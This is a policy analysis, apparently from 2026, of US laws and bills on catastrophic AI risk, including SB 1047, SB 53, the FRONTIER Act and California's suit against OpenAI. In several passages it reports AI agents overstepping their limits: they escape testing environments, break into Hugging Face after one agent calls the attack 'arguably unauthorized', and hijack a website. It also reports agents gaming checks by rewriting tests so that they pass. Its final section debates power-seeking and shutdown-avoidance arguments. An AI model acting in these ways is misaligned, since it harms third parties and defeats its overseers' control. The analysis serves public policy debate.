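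*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines a system as superintelligent if it shows capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", which would include toppling or weakening the U.S. government.

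The definition based on human performance may already cover models on sale. Leading models can write software, translate between dozens of languages, summarize contracts and answer graduate-level science questions at least as well as most people. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. That term usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. If Astra does qualify, it probably already meets the bill's definition of superintelligence.

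The sponsors seem to have meant something more powerful. Their announcement describes systems that "surpass human intelligence", and Sanders wrote on X about a mind "smarter than any human". Matching a typical adult, surpassing people in general and outperforming the best expert in every field are different standards. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, but that would depend heavily on how regulators interpreted "broad range". The Hawley and Blumenthal bill avoids part of this problem by requiring "superhuman" performance.

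The definition based on disempowerment is closer to what worries people about superintelligence, but much harder to test. Nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government by letting it try, so regulators would have to test related abilities, such as hacking, deception and long-term planning, and decide how much of each was enough. Whether a system met the definition would also depend on what people had connected it to, because a model that runs weapons and power grids could do far more damage than the same model on an isolated computer.

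Under this definition, even a completely obedient model would qualify if a dictator could use it to take power from everyone else. That makes sense if the aim is to prevent disempowerment, but it means the bill covers misuse as well as loss of control.

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place. The agency would monitor models for dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and supervise their removal and the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the rules would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. According to Tom's Guide, the prison terms would apply to certain company decision-makers and outsiders who acted recklessly, and companies could lose their authorization to operate.

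Because the penalties are so severe, the vague definition is a legal problem as well as a practical one. American courts can strike down criminal laws that do not give people fair warning of what they prohibit, and an executive could reasonably ask which humans a model must match, and at how many tasks. The sponsors introduced the bill in September, and it was still in committee in November.

### Acting before anyone is hurt

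Supporters of these bills want the government to be able to act before a disaster. Lieu points out that officials had to improvise with export controls in June, and argues that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". His office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to be able to shut their models down. The poll does not show support for any particular rule about when the government may use that capability.

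Arnold and Llerena make a similar argument about reporting. If companies have to report only incidents that kill people or cause enormous damage, the government will mostly learn about events it would have heard of anyway. Reports are most useful when they describe a failure that did little harm but could do far more next time. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was such a failure, as were the similar incidents that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed.

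The main objection to a trigger that requires no harm is that ordinary malfunctions would set it off. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to fix software so that it passes a set of tests, and the agent rewrites the tests instead. The agent has arguably pursued a goal nobody intended, which would be a loss-of-control scenario under the Kill Switch Act. METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tasks. If a company's agents handled 10 million tasks a day and did something like this in 0.1% of them, the company would have 10,000 possible incidents to report daily, and officials would struggle to find the few that mattered.

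The bill's defenders can reply that any order must be proportionate, so nobody would shut down a model over a rewritten test. That addresses the worry about shutdowns, but reports would still be compulsory for every covered incident.

Critics also argue that intent is hard to establish in a machine. The texts use words such as "evading", "deceptive", "sabotage" and "intention", which normally describe people. Courts infer a person's intent from what the person did and wrote. Investigators could do something similar in July because the agents left written reasoning, in which one of them described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" before the group went ahead. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behavior, and another model might leave no such record.

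Legislators can avoid much of this difficulty by describing what a system did. Investigators can establish from computer records whether a model gained access to its own weights, changed a safety restriction or entered another company's network without permission. They do not need to decide whether it meant to deceive anyone. Arnold and Llerena would keep loss of control and deception as sufficient but not necessary grounds for a report. They would also require reports of unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards.

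They recommend broad definitions for duties that place little burden on companies and narrower ones for heavier duties. The Kill Switch Act instead uses one definition of a covered incident for both written reports and federal shutdown orders. Congress could require a report whenever a model gets out of its test environment, and reserve shutdown orders for systems that have done serious damage or that their developers have failed to bring back under control.

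## From definitions to duties

California's legislature has passed two bills with much the same idea of catastrophe but very different duties for developers. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers responsible for preventing critical harm. SB 53, which he signed a year later, mostly requires them to publish how they try to prevent such harm and to report serious failures. Once legislators have defined a catastrophe, they still have to decide whether to regulate AI models or their uses, whether to step in before or after harm occurs, and how many developers to cover.

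### The duties in SB 1047

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Before training one, a developer had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down completely. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent this. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. The bill also required yearly outside audits and a report of any safety incident within 72 hours. CSIS points out that the bill also placed duties on auditors and on companies that sell computing power.

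Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed it as an inequality. A company is careless if it skips a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L.

If better monitoring of test agents costs $50 million and would remove a 1% chance of a $10 billion cyberattack, the expected saving is $100 million, so a reasonable developer buys the monitoring. If the chance is only 0.1%, the expected saving falls to $10 million and the developer can reasonably decline. Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe to within a factor of ten, so a judge would probably look at what other careful developers do.

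The state attorney general could have sued for up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation, but only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model trained with $500 million of computing, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $50 million. Because a developer might be unable to pay for a catastrophe, the duties that applied before any harm mattered more than the penalties.

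### Newsom's objections

Eight of California's members of Congress told Newsom that the worries behind the bill were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. Newsom vetoed it for different reasons. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wrote in a passage of the veto message quoted by KQED that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a risky setting, so a large model would face strict standards even when used for trivial tasks.

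The objection about size is stronger now that some leading models are trained with less computation than SB 1047's threshold. But it is a weak reason to prefer SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

The objection about setting is weaker, at least for the harms SB 1047 addressed. Rules on use work when the user is easy to find and wants to obey the law, as a hospital usually does. Requiring hospitals to check the doses from a faulty drug-dosing system would probably prevent more deaths than any duty on the company that trained the model. But a terrorist will ignore rules on use, and the same model can help with homework in one conversation and a nerve agent in the next. In July 2026, most of the activity in the attack on Hugging Face came from a model that OpenAI had never released, so there was no customer whose use the state could have regulated.

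### What SB 53 kept

After the veto, Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt his proposal on the "trust, but verify" approach of Newsom's expert group, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The final law requires much less verification than SB 1047 would have.

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preventing harm | Reasonable care; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
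| Shutdown | Ability to shut a model down completely | No duty |
| Outside audit | Every year | No duty, but developers disclose any use of outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees, and for some contractors and advisers | Protection for employees who work on safety risks |
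| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation; 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

All developers of frontier models must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework (MultiState, 2025). These larger companies must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The summaries are confidential, but they are the part of the law best suited to a danger like the one in July, which arose inside a laboratory.

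The law leaves the content of a framework largely to the company. The California State Assembly's privacy committee wrote that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty, which gives it a reason to honor its published promises but also a reason to make them vague. A promise to review every alert within an hour is much easier to break than a promise of "appropriate monitoring".

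Whistleblowers could help expose a company that ignores its own framework, since outsiders rarely see inside a laboratory. SB 53 protects employees who warn of a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or of a violation of the law, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. But late amendments narrowed who is eligible and weakened other safeguards, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer who maintains servers and notices that AI agents have reached the internet may not qualify, because assessing risk is not the engineer's job.

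New York made a similar retreat. The first version of the RAISE Act prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law relies instead on published frameworks and incident reports. It still keeps the 72-hour deadline and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. CSIS notes that, unlike SB 53, the law has no whistleblower protections.

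### From disclosure to blocking a release

American legislators have enacted or proposed stronger tools than disclosure. What separates them is mainly who decides whether a developer has done enough.

| Tool, from weakest to strongest | Example | Who judges the developer's precautions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | SB 53 | The developer, with the public able to read its framework |
| Compulsory outside audit | Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires |
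| Licensed verifier | FRONTIER Act | A private organization with a federal license |
| Emergency order | FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary, subject to review in court |
| Duty of care, with power to block a release | Senate negotiations, 2026 | The federal government, subject to challenge in court |

According to CSIS, California legislators added an outside audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before passing the bill, and New York removed one from RAISE after fierce opposition. Illinois kept its requirement in SB 315. In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that create standards for AI audits and a state registry of auditors. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the laws, said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that industry should not "grade its own homework". However, standards for auditors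 do not by themselves require frontier developers to hire an auditor.

An accurate compliance audit can also miss a danger. If a framework requires a company to test whether its model can help with biological weapons, a company that runs the test will pass the audit even if the test is too easy. The FRONTIER Act would address this by using two kinds of review. Large developers would need an annual audit of whether they follow their frameworks. Very large ones would also have to retain a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions are good enough, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from the Office of Representative Trahan.

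The standard for that judgment is lenient. A verifier would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The model described earlier has a small chance of helping to start a pandemic, which amounts to 100 expected deaths a year, or about $1.4 billion at the Department of Transportation's value per life. If the model brought in $20 billion of benefits a year, it would pass even if the risk were ten times higher. The people who might die need not be the ones who benefit. A verifier could reasonably give extra weight to irreversible harm, but the bill's summary does not include that instruction.

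Developers would also choose and pay their verifiers, much as banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds before 2008. The sponsors evidently saw the risk of a conflict of interest, since verifiers would need a federal license and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether they were independent of the industry.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. Violations could cost $10 million a day. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one up to 90 unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The secretary would have to explain the order, state what would end it, and justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one. Anthropic had none of these protections when the Commerce Department restricted Fable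 in June.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still claim to be acting for another reason, such as keeping technology from foreign armies, which was roughly the legal theory they used against Fable.

### The Senate's duty of care

A general duty of care would go further because it would apply even without a finding that disaster was close. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar spent September 2026 negotiating one. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies with the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and that the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe. A company could challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators had not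 settled how much power the government would have, and they had published no text.

Cruz and Klobuchar also seem to have had different dangers in mind. Cruz wrote of catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, while Klobuchar wanted government experts to verify and test models for "the greatest risks", as Reuters reported. A duty limited to biological or nuclear threats would not cover the July break-in.

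The word "catastrophic" keeps this duty much narrower than another one before the Senate. In March, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft that would make AI developers liable for many kinds of foreseeable harm, including financial loss, damaged reputations and psychological anguish, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). Most of her bill would work through lawsuits after someone had been harmed, while the September proposal would let officials act before harm occurred.

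When the talks stalled, Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session after the election. No agreed bill has emerged since. His party loses the Senate majority in January. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on his committee, is the natural choice to replace him as chair, and she has her own plan for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

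### Compute thresholds

Almost all of these duties depend on a count of training operations, and Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models fell below 10^26 suggests that the count is becoming a poor guide. SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic, because training one model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, but many of the duties apply only to the models above it. Under the text of SB 53 published by Counsel Stack, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving smaller models. If a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations broke into a hospital's computers and killed a patient, Anthropic would not have to file the report that a larger model would require.

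A company whose models all stayed below 10^26 operations would have no duties as a frontier developer, however capable the models were. Legislators can reduce this problem by counting more of the computation that goes into a model, and the laws differ on how much they count.

| Law or bill | Threshold | Training counted after the first run | Who can change the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
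| SB 53 | 10^26 | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Any "substantial modification" | Congress, or the Commerce Department if it raises the number |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Methods meant to improve the model before release, including making synthetic data | The European Commission, in either direction |

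Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and then upgrades it ten times, using 5 × 10^24 each time. The total is 1.1 × 10^26. Under SB 53, the model would cross the threshold with the ninth upgrade, provided the upgrades count as fine-tuning or something similar. Under the FRONTIER Act, it might never cross, because the Commerce Department could decide that none of the upgrades was substantial. The department would have 180 days to write criteria for substantial upgrades, and it could close the gap by adding small upgrades together.

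Counting computation better won't help regulators cover a model that needs less of it. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028. To keep covering models with that ability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold, but the FRONTIER Act lets the department only raise it.

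Trahan's office does not explain this choice, beyond saying that the thresholds should reach developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. One plausible reason is that computing gets cheaper, so a fixed number would gradually cover ordinary companies that nobody meant to regulate. Another is that a threshold that only rises stops an agency from extending its own powers to thousands of companies without asking Congress. Both concerns are reasonable, but the sponsors could address them by letting the department designate individual models on evidence of dangerous abilities, as the European Commission can.

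The FRONTIER Act also sorts developers partly by money. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A very large one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending. This improves on California's revenue test, because spending is a better sign of serious research than sales are. But a developer must meet both conditions, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion on a secret superintelligence project and sold nothing would not need a framework, an audit or a verifier. Because it released nothing, it would not have to publish a report on its models either. It would still have to report any critical safety incident it noticed.

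### How the definition limits preemption

A federal law's definition of catastrophic risk can also determine which state laws it overrides. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate the companies that use AI. At least eight states are suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbots, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those suits could generally continue because rules against deceiving customers don't concern catastrophic risk.

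A narrow definition therefore leaves more room for the states. The bill's definition does not cover a model that gives thousands of patients the wrong dose by mistake, so Illinois could require developers to report such errors. If Congress widened the definition to include deaths from these errors, it would extend the federal duties to them and probably take that power away from Illinois. A legislator who wants strong federal and state rules on accidents would have to use one definition for the federal duties and another for the limits on state law.

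The effect of the word "new" is also uncertain. It suggests that existing state laws would survive, but the section-by-section summary says the clause is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, RAISE and Illinois SB 315, which already exist. A court might read the clause as blocking only later additions, or it might decide that the sponsors meant to displace all three.

SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive because they fall outside the areas the federal bill lists, which are transparency, auditing and incident reporting. A state law that required developers to take reasonable care or to be able to shut a model down, as SB 1047 would have, might survive too. The federal bill could therefore displace the milder laws that states have enacted but leave room for the stricter one that Newsom vetoed, unless a court found that the stricter law conflicted with the federal scheme.

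Trahan's November outline of a rewrite avoids much of this by setting a federal minimum that states may exceed. According to Reuters, the Senate negotiators were considering something closer to a ceiling, which would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks. Under a ceiling, a weak federal duty is worse for safety than no federal law, at least in states that already had a stronger duty.

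President Trump has tried to get a similar result without Congress. His December 2025 order told officials to consider withholding broadband money and other grants from states with "onerous" AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states". States that keep such laws could lose federal money, but the laws stay in force unless Congress or a court displaces them.

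### Results under SB 53

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and its clearest result is the frameworks that developers have published. Anthropic released one in December 2025 to comply with the law, shortly before the deadline. Several large developers had already published similar documents after the Seoul summit, so the law's main contribution was to make them compulsory and penalize companies that don't follow them.

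The first public dispute over compliance came in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act on its own over long periods, and said the wording of the framework, which it had written itself, was ambiguous.

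Much less is known about incidents. Developers report them to the Office of Emergency Services, which does not publish individual reports. Its first annual summary is due in 2027. At a hearing in August, Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. She also said that when the law passed, no frontier company's models were dangerous enough to trigger a report. State officials decided that the attack on Hugging Face did not require a report. Mission Local reported that SB 53 also did not cover later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta, or a case in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

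The events of the summer make it hard to believe that there are few reports because few serious incidents have occurred. Either the law requires too little or companies are reading it narrowly, and outsiders cannot tell which. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that the state's choices about this will also affect other governments, because New York and Illinois have copied much of the law.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has been preparing to enforce it. In 2025 he announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). He opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and sent OpenAI a subpoena around the start of October. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)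 says that developers are legally responsible for keeping their models from carrying out cyberattacks, during testing as well as after release. But when he went to court, he relied on much older laws.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code provision on public nuisances. SB 53 might still matter to the case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices and so lets the state rely on violations of other statutes.

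The unfair competition claim partly concerns whether OpenAI misled people when it assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that, weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and that it broke its own internal policies. California does not have to show that anyone died or that the damage reached $1 billion. Showing that the assurances were likely to mislead people would prove a large part of its case.

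A public nuisance affects a community or a considerable number of people, and in its nuisance claim the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. California has used this theory successfully before. In 2017 an appeals court upheld much of a judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes. But lead paint was already in people's houses, whereas OpenAI's tests have not yet harmed most Californians. OpenAI can also argue that the attack wronged Hugging Face, which could bring its own suit.

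The state's best answer is that the attack was not isolated. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Some of these cases may have been trivial, and Bonta says OpenAI has refused to provide the details that would show how serious each one was. NPR also reports an allegation that the company discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, which SB 53's whistleblower rules are supposed to prevent.

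OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. He pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta rejects the idea that the attack was a freak event and calls it "the predictable result of an internal culture". No court has ruled on these claims.

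The penalties would depend on how a judge counted violations. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The two defendants would owe a total of $400,000 if the judge counted each of the 80 losses of control as a violation, or $5 billion if the judge counted a million misled users instead. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made from the alleged misconduct.

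An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the money. A judge could require the company to isolate its agents better, monitor them more closely and stop a test if an agent escapes. That would give OpenAI, but not its competitors, a duty much like the duty of reasonable care in SB 1047.

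## The argument for regulating on catastrophic risk, premise by premise

California sued OpenAI after the company's agents had already broken into Hugging Face. Supporters of SB 1047, the FRONTIER Act and the European rules want the law to work earlier than that, and most of them rely on some version of the same argument:

1. Advanced AI could do enormous harm.
2. The probability of such harm is not negligible.
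3. Courts and markets cannot correct it afterwards, because the harm may be irreversible or exceed what a company can pay.
4. Rules can reduce the risk at an acceptable cost.
5. Governments should therefore make rules before the harm occurs.

A person could accept the first four claims and still think governments should wait until they know more. The argument also lacks a probability threshold below which a government may ignore a risk.

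### The size of the harm

The first premise is easiest to defend for biological weapons. The 1918 influenza killed perhaps 50 million people though nobody designed it, so an engineered disease could plausibly kill as many. To cause such a catastrophe, AI would only have to help someone make the disease. Loss of control is harder to judge because no machine has ever done harm on that scale, and people who expect it rely mostly on theory.

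The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will be so disruptive. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that even very capable AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because institutions change slowly, and that people would therefore have time to notice dangers and fix them. This argument is a good objection to forecasts in which AI soon runs every hospital and power grid, but it is less reassuring about attacks. A terrorist can use a model on the day of its release, and Mythos found flaws in operating systems that people had been using for years.

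A few philosophers doubt that human extinction would be a catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, mentions some of their reasons: adding happy people to the world may not make it better, future people might suffer, and humanity's successors might be wiser than humans. Governments don't have to settle this, because an event that killed everyone now alive would be terrible for those people, whatever one thinks about future generations.

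### Can anyone estimate the probability?

In a July 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, but no past events resemble extinction by AI. Astronomers can use the laws of motion to predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, but nobody has a comparable theory of what advanced AI will do. That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesswork expressed as a number. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* makes the related criticism that people mostly describe extinction risk in "comparatively vague" terms without tracing how extinction would come about.

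Some forecasters have good records on elections and wars, but those records are little help with very rare events. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is one in a million and a forecaster puts it at 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. A common scoring method squares the difference between the forecast and what happened. If the disaster does not occur, the penalty is 0.01², or 0.0001, too small to affect anyone's reputation.

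Surveys indicate how much the guesses vary. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 for experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on shorter-term questions.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | 5% |
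| A different group of the same researchers | The same outcome, because humans cannot control AI | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

The first two answers are inconsistent. Extinction through loss of control is one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. The researchers' answers evidently depended a lot on the question's wording.

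In the tournament, participants spent months discussing the risks and could win prizes for persuasive arguments, but the gap between the two groups hardly narrowed. Some of their shorter-term forecasts can now be checked, and both groups underestimated the speed of progress. The superforecasters gave about a 2% chance, and the experts about 9%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. But the participants who did better on short-term questions were not consistently more or less worried about extinction, so we can't use these results to decide whose forecasts for 2100 to believe.

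Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a number this uncertain can't settle a close decision. But the uncertainty doesn't make the risk negligible, because someone who distrusts all the estimates has no better basis for estimating zero. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, or about one chance in 260, implies about 30 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion.

Governments also often act on risks without reliable data on how frequently they occur. In 1969 NASA isolated the Apollo 11 astronauts for three weeks after they left the moon, in case they had brought back dangerous microbes. Nobody could calculate the chance of that from experience, because no one had been to the moon before. NASA dropped the precaution after Apollo 14, once several crews had returned without any sign of lunar life.

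A critic can reply that the quarantine was cheap and inconvenienced very few people. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept many measures like that. They want governments to adopt policies worth having whether the risk is high or low, such as better defenses against pandemics and hacking. They object to restricting AI development, partly because they think a democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom based on a belief that reasonable people can reject. Their case is therefore much stronger against the Sanders and Casar ban on superintelligence than against a duty to report a break-in.

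### Would AI systems seek power?

Some philosophers have tried to do better than guesswork by breaking the danger into steps. Joe Carlsmith's version, from 2021, has six claims about the period up to 2070. People will be able to build powerful AI agents. They will have strong incentives to do so. It will be much harder to build agents with the right aims than agents with the wrong aims that still look attractive to use. Some of the latter will seek power over people in damaging ways. This will grow into the full disempowerment of humanity, and that will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave each claim a probability, assuming that the previous ones were true, and multiplied them:

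0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

The method shows where people disagree, but it doesn't make the inputs more reliable. Someone who halved the third, fourth and fifth numbers would get 0.6%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Thorstad disputes the reasoning behind the third and fourth claims, which is that power is useful for almost any goal, so almost any capable agent will seek it. Money is useful for most people's goals too, but few people would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about others and about the law. Carlsmith's conclusion depends on many AI systems wanting power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it, and Thorstad thinks nobody has shown that they would.

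One common argument is that developers will give their systems the wrong goals by mistake. Stuart Russell imagines a machine told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, which gives every living person tumors to run more trials. Thorstad replies that a small error need not be dangerous, since a system that put slightly too much weight on people drinking green tea would have the wrong goals but do little damage. Modern language models also interpret instructions much better than Russell's machine does. When Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up its research, the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

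A more formal argument comes from theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified version, a machine can either shut down or stay on and choose among three other outcomes. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four outcomes. Shutting down gets the highest reward in only six of them, so the machine does best by staying on in the other 18.

Thorstad replies by adding a place called Dreamland, which the machine can enter but never leave, and where it can only do harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland contains 96 of the 100 outcomes, the best outcome will be there in 96% of the assignments. By the same reasoning, most machines would go to Dreamland. If that seems absurd, because a sensible machine would treat all these outcomes as much alike, then we can't learn much about shutdown by counting outcomes either. Developers also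 don't assign rewards at random. Their training, though imperfect, makes some goals far more likely than others.

This is a convincing criticism of using the theorems to predict what real systems will do. The test with GPT-4o is much weaker evidence, because a model can give the right answer and then act differently. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents went ahead with an attack that one of them had described as possibly unauthorized. However, their goal was only to get the answers to a test, which is very far from ruling the world.

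Thorstad concludes that governments need a stronger argument for the attention they give to existential risk, and mentions SB 1047 as a bill aimed largely at that risk. But people could cause much of the critical harm the bill covers by using a model that follows their instructions, so someone who agreed with all of Thorstad's philosophy could still have voted for it.

### Courts and markets after the fact

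The third premise relies partly on the limits of compensation, since no company can pay for a loss many times larger than its own value. Defenders of ordinary liability law reply that courts could make developers pay earlier, when the damage is still small. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages for a minor accident if it shows that the developer had been running a much larger risk. If an accident did $50 million of damage but had a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion, the court would add $10 billion in punitive damages, which would give other developers a strong reason to be careful.

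The proposal is attractive because it leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, who usually knows more than a regulator. But the court would have to decide whether the chance was 1% or 0.01%, which is the difficulty Narayanan and Kapoor describe. American courts would probably also cut the award, because the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. In this case they would be 200 times the compensation.

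Compulsory insurance can also fall short of the damage. American nuclear operators must contribute to a shared fund that could pay about $16 billion after an accident, while an official Japanese estimate put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at nearly $200 billion. A fund like this could still cover a $10 billion cyberattack.

Customers can also make companies more careful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of what AI researchers around the world agree on, reports that worries about safety have become a leading obstacle to businesses adopting AI. A bank that refuses to buy an unreliable agent gives its developer a good reason to improve it. The bank has much less reason to ask whether the model could help a stranger make a virus, since most of the victims would not be the developer's customers.

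The FRONTIER Act would weaken liability in one respect. Under the House of Representatives text, nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. The victim would have to prove the misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence". Without some protection, a single lawsuit could bankrupt a verifier. But a careless verifier would face little legal risk under the bill, which therefore depends heavily on the Commerce Department to maintain standards.

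### Rules at an acceptable cost

Nuclear power is the usual warning about the fourth premise. Paul Libus, a lawyer at the firm Van Ness Feldman, argues that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tries to eliminate "even the most remote and improbable risks" and ignores the benefits of new reactors. Those benefits include fewer deaths. By common estimates, coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power kills about 0.03, including the victims of Chernobyl and Fukushima. If strict rules led a country to burn coal instead, they probably caused more deaths than they prevented. A rule that delayed a medical breakthrough by AI could have the same effect.

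Supporters of AI regulation can reply that most of the rules on offer are far less strict. Complying with SB 53 costs little compared with what frontier developers spend on training, but the law did not even produce a report on the attack on Hugging Face. A rule strong enough to have stopped that attack, such as compulsory isolation and monitoring of test agents, would cost more. The premise requires a single rule that is both cheap and effective, so it is not enough to cite SB 53 as evidence that rules are cheap and SB 1047 as evidence that they would work.

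Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, thinks the FRONTIER Act comes close, partly because it would not write today's technical standards into law. He expects verifiers to compete for a reputation for good work, since no developer wants a slow, incompetent or expensive verifier.

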